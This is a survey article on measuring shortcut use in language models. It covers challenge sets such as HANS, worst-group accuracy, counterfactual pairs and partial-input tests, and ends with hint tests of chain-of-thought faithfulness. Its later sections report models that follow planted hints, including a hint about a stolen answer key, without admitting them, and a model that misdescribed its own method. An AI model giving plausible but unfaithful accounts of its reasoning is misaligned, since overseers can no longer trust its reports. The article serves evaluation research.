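# Measuring shortcut use in language models whose answers and explanations look correct

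## Why a correct answer and a good explanation do not rule out a shortcut

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user types, which lets it answer questions, sort documents and solve problems in words. Researchers judge these models mostly by testing them on a fixed set of questions and counting the correct answers. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer to most questions on such a test but is not the ability the test's designers want to measure. The cue is the feature of the input that the shortcut relies on.

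Suppose an online shop wants a model to sort customer reviews into "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". Most people who write the word "refund" are complaining, so a model can do well by answering "dissatisfied" when the word appears and "satisfied" otherwise. Here "refund" is the cue. This shortcut fails on "The refund came the next day, lovely people, will order again" and on "The lamp died within a week", which doesn't mention a refund. Both reviews are conflict items, which are test items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

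The problem is older than chatbots. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected failures from image recognition, language processing and game playing, and argued that many were symptoms of the same problem, shortcut learning. In one case, a program detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's usual pneumonia rate.

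The experimenters also trained a small neural network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between position and shape. It could have solved the original task using shape, position or even the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on more pictures from the same source could not have shown which rule it had learned. That required an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source than the training data.

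### Two models with the same score

The shop's reviews show that a total score can completely hide the difference. Suppose the refund rule gives the right label on 900 of 1,000 reviews (the numbers are invented) and the other 100 are conflict items. One model only applies the refund rule. A second reads the reviews competently but errs on one in ten, at random. A third applies the refund rule to a random half of the reviews and reads the other half as the second model does. All three score about 90%.

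| Model | Correct on the 900 items where the cue agrees with the label | Correct on the 100 conflict items | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue only | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 900 (90%) |
| Competent, errs at random on 10% | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Half and half | 855 (95%) | 45 (45%) | 900 (90%) |

Total accuracy is 0.9 times the accuracy on items where the cue agrees with the correct answer, plus 0.1 times the accuracy on conflict items. The cue follower gets every item in the first group right and every conflict item wrong, so it scores 90%. Any other mix of the two strategies also scores 90%, so total accuracy in this example doesn't show how much a model relies on the cue. If a competent reader instead erred on 12% of items, it would score 88% and rank below the cue follower.

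Researchers have therefore built test sets entirely from conflict items, called challenge sets. A low score on these items may not be due to the cue, because a model may tend to answer "dissatisfied" whatever the review contains. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding cues that text classifiers rely on, controls for this. It takes examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue suggests, and measures how often the model gives the cue's label anyway. It then compares that rate with the rate on examples without the cue, and only cues with a significantly higher rate go on to further testing. This comparison accounts for a general tendency to give one label, but contented customers who mention refunds may also tell more complicated stories, which are harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the word. Ruling that out requires counterfactual pairs, which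 are two inputs that differ only in the feature under test.

### A cue in the data and a cue in use

The refund rule works on 900 of 1,000 reviews because of a pattern in the reviews, which exists before anyone trains a model. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) measures such patterns in a dataset where a model must choose between two statements to complete an argument. A cue's coverage is the share of items in which it appears in only one option. Its productivity is the share of those items in which that option is correct. The strongest single-word cue, "not", had 66% coverage and 65% productivity in the training data. A rule that picks the option with "not", and guesses at random when both or neither option contains it, would therefore get about 60% right, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

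Such a count shows that a cue is available and useful, but not whether a given model uses it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) applies the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a misleading correlation in the data. Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish the "shortcut opportunities" in a dataset from the decision rule a network ends up with. A model could also have relied on a subtler cue that the 2019 count missed, since it covered only single words and pairs of adjacent words.

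### When a quick method is no fault

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. A pupil who has to multiply 98 by 14 can work out 100 × 14 and subtract 2 × 14, which gives 1,372. If the question is multiple choice and only one option ends in 2, the pupil can also notice that 8 × 4 ends in 2 and choose that option without working out the product. A teacher who wants to test long multiplication will regard this last-digit trick as a way round the test, but one who wants to test a feel for numbers will be pleased to see it.

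*SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "shortcut" for quick arithmetic methods such as rounding and elimination by last digit, and treats using them well as a skill. Its benchmark of 4,800 arithmetic items measures that skill, and tests for misuse by matching items that suit a quick method with control items on which none works. The study covered five fairly small or older models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. When models were asked whether a problem had a quick solution, the share of control items for which they correctly said no was as low as 0%. Encouraging the models to use numerical intuition reduced accuracy on control items by up to 12%. "Shortcut" therefore has two senses in the literature, one of them favorable, and readers have to check which one an author means.

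Technical definitions still depend on a judgment about purpose. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews how researchers decide that a correlation is "spurious". Very few of the papers it covers relied on the statistical meaning, a correlation without causation. Researchers asked instead whether the correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it did harm. The metal token on the X-rays is spurious by all of these criteria, but other cues are spurious by only some of them. The brightness of the night predicts the height of the tide, because the moon's phase affects both, and a program that forecast tides from brightness might do reasonably well. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their failure to transfer to harder conditions, so the program may not be using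 a shortcut by their definition. It would be using one if the test were meant to show whether it could work out tides from their causes. Defining shortcuts by the ability under test seems the better choice for tests of reasoning, but it requires somebody to state that ability before measuring shortcut use.

A model sometimes needs to use a word that looks like a shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that have no bearing on the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features that matter but do not determine the label alone, such as negation. A model that ignored "not" would misread "not worth the money". A metric that counted every reaction to "not" as shortcut use would therefore penalize even a model that read every sentence correctly.

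### What the explanation adds

Current models usually write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. A reader can check every line, but the text may not be a record of how the model arrived at 30. Many researchers assume that it is. Barez and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from the period up to June 2025. It classified 217 of them as resting part of their method or safety case on that assumption, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

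*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect what actually produced the answer. A model trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes it reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

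Jacovi and Goldberg draw two conclusions about measurement. First, people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would be grading plausibility; if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. This leaves no known correct answers for checking faithfulness, which is why some researchers build models whose shortcut they know in advance. Second, showing that explanations improve users' decisions does not establish that the explanations are faithful. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection with how the system decided. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,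 therefore treats usefulness as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring how faithful explanations are, for which tasks and on which kinds of input, instead of asking whether they are faithful. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation doesn't match how the model works.

### Answer, explanation and dependence

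A metric may measure whether the answer is right, whether the explanation is sound and honest, or what the answer causally depends on (the factors that would change the answer if someone changed them). A model can fail on any one of these while appearing to do well on the others.

A model can give a wrong answer without taking a shortcut or misreporting its reasoning. For example, a customer might write "You get what you pay for" about a lamp, meaning that it was cheap and nasty. The model takes this as praise and explains that the phrase suggests fair value. It did rely on the phrase, as it said, but misunderstood it.

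Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a well-known case in which only the explanation fails. Researchers at the company traced part of the computation inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The sum is correct and both paths use the numbers in the question, but the explanation is unfaithful. Anthropic warns that its tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, so the model may have used more than these two paths. Barez and colleagues list the case under "latent shortcuts", but if the task was only to add, the model's only apparent mistake was describing its method incorrectly.

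A model's answer and explanation can both look right even when the answer does not depend on the reasons given. A customer writes, "The lamp arrived cracked, nobody answers my emails and I want a refund." The model answers "dissatisfied" and cites the cracked lamp and the unanswered emails. Those are good reasons and the label is correct. Yet if the model is the cue follower from the table, deleting "and I want a refund" would change its answer to "satisfied", even though the text would still mention the crack and the emails. Reading the explanation more carefully would not reveal this.

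An explanation's soundness is also separate from its honesty. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: its steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, they leave out no critical cause, and they follow proper standards of reasoning. They call the four jointly necessary but grant that the last is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and a faithful account would then show that. The concession seems right, and it is clearer to treat soundness separately. In one variant of their triangle example, the model writes that the third side is 16 and later adds 13 without comment, so the written steps are unsound although the final answer is correct. In another, someone has inserted the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the question, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from,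 so the explanation is not honest about its source.

Relying on a cue and failing to mention it are separate faults. A model that writes "the customer mentions a refund, so the customer is dissatisfied" has described its rule faithfully but will still get all 100 conflict items wrong. Training it to mention its cues more often would improve its explanations but leave that score at zero. Leaving the word "refund" out of an explanation is a fault only if the word affected the answer, so anyone who wants to count these omissions must first show that the model used the cue.

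## Tests that change the input so that the shortcut fails

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a cue by changing the input so that the cue points to a wrong answer, then checking whether the model gives that answer. Most of these tests require only the model's answers. They differ in which answers they compare, and the comparison determines which other explanations for a failure remain possible.

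### HANS and conflict items

Much of this work began with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If it does, the correct label is "entailment". For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models got such items right with a cruder rule, answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This rule gives the same answer when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply the hypothesis.

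The test set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is built around three such rules. Each rule in the table after the first is a special case of the one above it.

| Rule | What it assumes | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise implies any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
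| Constituent | The premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

The training data favored these rules. In MNLI, the standard training set, McCoy and his co-authors found 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify those correctly with a separate rule for negation and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

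For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in any role, so that a model couldn't solve an item by ruling out implausible events, such as a book reading a student. They used only verbs that appeared in the required constructions at least 50 times in the training data.

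All four models did well on ordinary items, with BERT scoring highest at 84%. On HANS, the models were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it didn't, they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. Among the items where the rule failed, BERT scored 39% on those like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" → "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on swaps such as "The judge called the lawyer" → "The lawyer called the judge".

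HANS is somewhat hard even for people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on it, compared with 92% on ordinary items in earlier research. But they scored about the same when "entailment" was correct (75%) as when it was not (77%), whereas the models made nearly all their mistakes on items where the rules fail. This difference is better evidence of a shortcut than the models' low scores, which could partly reflect the difficulty of the items.

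### Accuracy on the worst group

The simplest metric from such a test is conflict accuracy:

conflict accuracy = conflict items answered correctly ÷ all conflict items

A single accuracy figure can hide a shortcut when there are several kinds of conflict item. Suppose the conflict items in the online shop's reviews are 80 complaints that do not mention a refund and 20 contented reviews that do, and a model gets 76 of the complaints and 2 of the contented reviews right (the numbers are invented). Its conflict accuracy is 78%, but it still treats "refund" as an almost certain sign of a complaint.

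Worst-group accuracy is designed to catch this. The tester sorts all items into groups by cue and correct label, here four groups, and works out the accuracy in each:

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any group

This model's lowest group score is at most 10%. The metric is unreliable when groups are small. In a group of 20 reviews, one answer changes the score by five points, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low by chance. A low score could also come from a general tendency to answer "dissatisfied" rather than from use of the cue "refund". That tendency would also lower the score on contented reviews without "refund", so the tester needs the scores for all the groups.

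### The relative drop

Another way to summarize the same data is to ask how much of a model's accuracy disappears when the cue stops helping:

relative drop = (accuracy where the cue agrees with the label − accuracy on conflict items) ÷ accuracy where the cue agrees with the label

A model that follows only the cue has a relative drop of 100%, and a model that ignores the cue should have a drop near zero if the two sets are equally hard. A model that scores 95% on agreeing items and 45% on conflict items has a drop of 53%.

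In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide data for this calculation with Shortcut Suite, which covers six types of shortcut. Three are the HANS rules. For the other three, they altered ordinary inference items in ways that should not change the correct label. They added a negated truism such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, repeated a phrase like "and red is red" five times at one end of a sentence, or rewrote the premise in biblical style. They tested eight models with four kinds of prompt, which asked for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, with or without three worked examples.

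The table shows some of their accuracies on the constituent items, half of which are conflict items, and the relative drop calculated from those accuracies.

| Model and prompt | Cue agrees with label | Conflict items | All items | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 96.7% | 80.0% | 88% | 17% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 96.0% | 94.0% | 95% | 2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, direct answer | 95.9% | 0.8% | 48% | 99% |
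| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, step by step | 53.9% | 41.7% | 48% | 23% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, direct answer with examples | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50% | 100% |

Written reasoning clearly helped GPT-4, but it did not improve LLaMA2-Chat-13B's overall accuracy. LLaMA2-Chat-13B gained 40.9 points on the conflict items and lost 42 points on the other half, so its total stayed at 48%, about chance. It had been answering "entailment" nearly every time, and it stopped doing so without getting any better at the task. Yuan and colleagues count this as a success for written reasoning because conflict accuracy rose. Reporting only conflict accuracy, or only the relative drop, would make the change look like a large improvement.

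ChatGLM3-6B probably doesn't use the overlap rule, even though its HANS results look as if it follows the rule perfectly. With the same prompt, it scored 35.6% on ordinary items, close to the roughly 33% a model would get by always answering "entailment", since the three labels are equally common. A tester can't distinguish always answering "entailment" from following the overlap rule using HANS alone, because every HANS item contains the cue. The four models from 2019 had done well on ordinary items, so they weren't simply answering "entailment" every time. To rule this out for other models, the tester also needs items without the cue.

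Added text raises a similar doubt, because it might lower accuracy just by distracting the model. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, its accuracy was 81.3% on ordinary items, 75.2% with the repeated phrases and 58.3% with the negated truism. The comparison is rough because the repeated phrases went in various positions, but it suggests that negation caused most of the drop with the truism. When GPT-4 answered directly, it also chose "contradiction" more often with the truism added, as it would if it associated negation with that label.

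One of Yuan and colleagues' main conclusions, that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason in writing, needs qualifying. With worked examples in the prompt, conflict accuracy on the constituent items fell steadily with size in the LLaMA2-Chat family, from 33.1% at 7 billion parameters to 12.1% at 13 billion and 1.6% at 70 billion. Without examples, accuracy was 25.4%, 0.8% and 34.9% at the same sizes, with no consistent trend.

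Shortcut Suite has five metrics. Besides accuracy, it records the confidence that models state, which rarely fell below 60% and was often far above their accuracy. The other three score the explanation:

- Semantic fidelity measures how similar the response is to the prompt, using numerical representations from BERT.
- Internal consistency is the share of responses in which a separate inference model finds no two steps with a probability of contradiction above one third.
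- Explanation quality is the average of the two.

None of these scores depends on what produced the answer, so they cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. The consistency score also seems to be a doubtful measure of consistency. GPT-4 got every lexical-overlap conflict item right when it reasoned step by step, yet only 11.3% of its explanations were scored as consistent. A good explanation of such an item has to mention a hypothesis that contradicts the premise, and the inference model may well have classified that as a self-contradiction.

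### Consistency across counterfactual pairs

The metrics so far compare different items, which may differ in difficulty. Counterfactual pairs avoid this by changing one feature of the same item. If the feature is a cue that should not matter, the calculation is:

pair consistency = pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice ÷ all pairs

For the shop, a pair might be "The lamp arrived cracked and I want a refund" and "The lamp arrived cracked and I want a replacement". If a model keeps its answer in 70 of 100 such pairs, its consistency is 70%. A model that always answers "dissatisfied" gets 100%, so testers should also count the pairs in which both answers are right. They can also build pairs that keep the cue but change the correct answer. The two premises about the judge and the actor form such a pair, and a model that relies on word overlap gives the same answer to both.

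Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, instead measure how far the edit moves the model's probability p for a label. They use the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

shift = log-odds with one value of the cue − log-odds with the other value

Suppose changing a name and pronouns from male to female raises the probability of "paralegal" from 0.60 to 0.90. The answer stays the same, but the log-odds go from 0.41 to 2.20, a shift of 1.79. Matton and colleagues average the shift over many texts and treat a cue as weak if the largest average is below 0.5. Opposite shifts cancel out in this average, so a cue that raises the log-odds in half the texts and lowers them by the same amount in the other half would look weak.

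One study trained six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to tell attorneys from paralegals using biographies in which gender matched occupation 95% of the time. It then tested them on biographies with that link reversed and measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random attorney and a random paralegal in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. When the training covered the text as well as the label, the models averaged 0.27. Averaging each model's predictions over a male and a female version of every biography raised this to 0.91, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. The models had evidently learned to recognise the occupations too, but gender was overriding this. Without this training, the same averaging only raised the score from 0.76 to 0.79, so ordinary versions of these models relied on gender much less.

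Good pairs are hard to make. Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus rewrite the biographies, but a rewrite can also change length or fluency, and then the pair no longer isolates the cue. In their other task, grading mathematical solutions that come with a user's opinion, one version of the input had the user say they were unsure. Comparing this neutral version with one that has no remark separates the effect of the opinion from the effect of having any remark.

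### Separating sentence structure from subject

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses edited prompts to test for a less obvious cue, sentence structure. If training questions about geography tend to share a structure, a model may treat that structure as a sign that it should name a country. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

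Memory could explain that answer as well, because a model may simply associate Paris with France. The experimenters therefore changed the wording and the subject separately. They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 artificial examples in which each type of fact, such as a country or a genre, had its own sentence structure. They then tested each fact in five wordings, first with its usual structure and then with one borrowed from another subject. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these results:

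| Wording | Share correct, usual structure | Share correct, borrowed structure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing key words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, but using a sentence structure from another subject cut it by more than half in the exact-wording version of the test. The model had clearly learned a false link between sentence structure and subject. Accuracy was poor with random words, however, so structure alone was not enough, and the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

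The evidence about models in ordinary use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested several of these models on classifying the sentiment of tweets, using prompts from a public training collection. Rewording the prompts with synonyms lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, but did not change it for Llama-4-Maverick. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on the collection.

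The way the study formed its two groups is also a problem. It could not check which structures had appeared with which subjects in each model's training data, so it counted a prompt as familiar if the model answered its exact wording correctly, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that fails a prompt will probably fail a reworded version too, whatever the reason for the first failure, so part of the drop comes from the method itself. OLMo-2-7B's scores also don't fit the predicted pattern well. A model that relies on structure should do well with antonyms and random words under familiar structures, but it scored 0.46 and 0.15. By the study's own scheme, this looks at least as much like reliance on particular words as reliance on structure. The training experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut, but we still don't know how often they do so in practice. The study did not test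 any reasoning models.

### Partial-input tests

A partial-input test removes the part of the input that a model should need. If the model still does well, something in the rest gives the answer away:

partial-input advantage = accuracy on the partial input − accuracy from guessing

With four answer options, guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 60% without seeing the question is 35 points above chance. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise, judged entailment far better than chance.

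A model can succeed on such a test without using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might bypass the question by choosing the can because it is the only drink. It might also more or less reconstruct the question, by working out that it is probably about recycling, and then answer it.

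Their toolkit is meant to separate the two. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are given only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and guess what the question was. A judge model then compares the guess with the real question. The toolkit flags an item as having a shortcut if the models' majority answer is correct but their guessed question doesn't match the real one.

This makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models could answer 83% of its items from the options alone, but the toolkit flagged only 6%. It flagged about a fifth of Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, and 31% of HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. On 271 items labelled by people, the best judge, GPT-5, matched their labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". The method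 also assumes that the model used the question it guessed to choose its answer. A model could instead choose the option that differs from the others and then make up a question to fit it, and the toolkit would miss that shortcut.

A flagged item only shows that a shortcut exists, because a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it. Balepur and colleagues gave ten models the full questions from 12 benchmarks. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the flagged items. They scored 77% on both flagged and unflagged items when the results were pooled, and did better on the flagged ones in only one benchmark. Removing the flagged items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. This does not prove that the models ignored the shortcuts, because the flagged items may have been harder in other ways.

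A more direct test would keep the question and replace the wrong options to remove the cue, but the new options need careful checking. MMLU-Pro, a revision of the general-knowledge test MMLU, added wrong options written by language models. The ten models averaged 63% accuracy on it, compared with 79% on the original. The share of items flagged for shortcuts was 12% in both, but the share flagged because a supposedly wrong option was actually right rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about how an element's atomic number changes, the correct answer is "zero", but "does not change" is listed as wrong. At least part of the fall in accuracy therefore probably comes from bad items.

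### Edge-case probes

Some testers write conflict items by hand, choosing unusual situations in which the obvious answer is wrong. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 such questions in 20 categories, based partly on published lists of model failures. For each category, it specifies the tempting rule, why that rule fails and what a person would need to notice. In one question, someone's boat needs repair, the repair dock is 100 metres along the shore, and the model is asked whether the person should walk or sail there. The intended answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock.

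Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 80.3%, the highest of the eight models, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions like the one about the boat. All eight models got the same three questions wrong in every run. Tang concludes that models fall back on surface rules when the correct answer requires overriding a common pattern.

That may be right, but the scores alone do not establish it. The questions are meant to be easy for people, but Tang had no formal human baseline. Some intended answers are also debatable. A boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail, and a sensible owner might walk over first to arrange a tow. In another question, someone whose internet connection is down must choose between googling the troubleshooting steps and calling the provider. Tang's answer is to call, but many people would google the steps on their phone. Each category has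 only five questions, so a 20-point difference within a category may reflect a single question.

A tester can separate these explanations by varying the cue and the catch independently. The boat question could have four versions, with wording that makes it clear that the boat can sail:

| Purpose of the trip | Dock 100 metres away | Dock 5 kilometres away |
|---|---|---|
| Have the boat repaired there | Sail (conflict item) | Sail |
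| Collect a receipt | Walk | Sail |

A model that relies only on distance gets three of the four right and fails the conflict item. Confusing wording, or a failure to recognise that the boat must be present, would not explain why a model fails at 100 metres but succeeds at 5 kilometres. If that pattern recurs over many such sets, distance is the likely cause. Asking people all four versions would reveal any doubtful labels. McCoy and colleagues made a similar check when they compared human accuracy on the two HANS labels.

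The control items in Zhuang and colleagues' arithmetic test work similarly, because they have the same wording and number of digits as the items that suit a quick method. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, models used quick methods in fewer than 40% of responses at the four-digit level. The prompt that encouraged numerical intuition lowered accuracy on the controls but raised it by up to 15% where a quick method was available. If the prompt had only made the models careless, accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of item. This difference is better evidence of misapplied methods than the models' readiness to say that a problem had a quick solution, which could come from a general tendency to say yes.

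### Shortcuts nobody thought of

All these tests are seriously limited because they only find shortcuts that someone thought of. McCoy and colleagues had to suspect the overlap rule before they could write items on which it fails, and Matton and colleagues had to know the cue and its possible values before they could edit it. A partial-input test requires less foresight, but it only finds cues in the part of the input that the tester keeps.

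A model can also pass a test by swapping one shortcut for another. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, and most of the models then did very well on it. In another experiment, with BERT, they left out from the extra examples passive sentences that imply the hypothesis, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which implies "The actor advised the lawyer", but kept passives that don't. BERT then got 0% of the omitted type right. It had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to answer "not entailed" whenever the premise was passive.

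Testing on data from a different source can expose a failure that nobody predicted. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a model on one collection of Urdu news and tested it on another. The model labelled 99.7% of the articles in the second collection as fake, although only half were. In the training collection, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35, while in the new collection both kinds averaged about 160 to 170. Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. But the two collections also covered different topics, so the test could not show that length was the cause. Showing that would require pairs of articles with the same content but different lengths.

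## Tests that compare what moves the answer with what the explanation says

If changing a feature of the input changes a model's answer, that feature influenced the answer. When the model has also written out its reasoning, a tester can check whether the reasoning mentions the feature. If it gives only good reasons instead, a user reading it won't learn that the model relied on a cue they might have objected to.

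### The hint test

Most researchers plant the cue themselves, as a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, because they then know exactly what they added. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on twelve reasoning models, which are models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The 498 questions covered general academic subjects and graduate-level science, and each went through the same steps:

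1. The model answers the plain question. Suppose it chooses C.
2. The tester asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say B.
3. If the model switches to B, the tester keeps the item as an influenced case. If it stays with C or moves to A or D, the item drops out.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought from the second run and decides whether it admits the hint's role.

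Two rates come out of this:

influence rate = influenced cases ÷ all questions asked with a hint

acknowledgment rate = influenced cases in which the chain of thought admits the hint's role ÷ all influenced cases

Both rates are needed to work out how often a model hides a hint's role. A model that follows 40% of hints and admits 90% of those cases hides the hint's role on 4% of questions, while one that follows only 10% of hints but admits 20% of those cases hides it on 8%. The two rates also seem to vary separately. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found that all eleven models they tested followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without mentioning them. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was about average at admitting it. GPT-5.5 was the least likely to admit following hints, although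 it followed them only moderately often.

Young used six kinds of hint. One moved the target answer to position A without adding any text, and it produced too few influenced cases to analyze. The other five gave these results across all twelve models:

| What the hint claims | Influenced cases | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
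| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags around the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models mentioned hints that looked like cheating more often than hints that appealed to consistency or authority. The overall rate of mentioning a hint was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend partly on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave quite different totals.

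The judge also needs a rule for what counts as an admission. Suppose a model chooses C without the hint and B with it. In its chain of thought, the model might argue for B and then add that the professor agrees, which mentions the hint but presents it as confirmation. Young told the judge to count only cases in which the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. With a rougher keyword count, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the admission in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword count can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will rarely learn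 about the hint.

### Correcting for chance switches

Some cases are counted as influenced even though the hint had no effect. A model may answer differently when asked the same question twice, and some of those random switches will be to the hinted option. There is then no influence for the reasoning to mention, but the case still lowers the acknowledgment rate.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, estimate the number of such cases from switches to options that the hint did not suggest. Let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to some other option, and n the number of options. Setting aside the original answer and the hinted option leaves n − 2 others. If random switches spread evenly over the options, about q ÷ (n − 2) of the questions will switch to the hinted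 option by chance. The share of influenced cases that the hint really caused is then:

α = 1 − q ÷ ((n − 2) × p)

corrected acknowledgment rate = acknowledgment rate ÷ α, with a maximum of 1

Suppose that out of 1,000 four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option on 200 and to one of the two other options on 60. Those 60 switches average 30 per option, so about 30 of the 200 switches to the hinted option are probably chance, and α is 0.85. If the reasoning admits the hint in 68 of the 200 cases, the raw rate is 34%, and dividing by α gives a corrected rate of 40%. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of correction to score hints.

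Other researchers deal with chance differently. Dhoot and colleagues measure how often a model picks the hinted option without the hint, and subtract that rate from the share of questions on which it follows the hint without mentioning it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses open-ended questions, where a random error is unlikely to match the hinted answer. Young's rates are not corrected for chance, so they may be somewhat too low.

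### The first results

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern of position, or an answer attributed to an authority. According to Young's summary, these features shifted answers across a range of reasoning tasks, but the written explanations never mentioned them.

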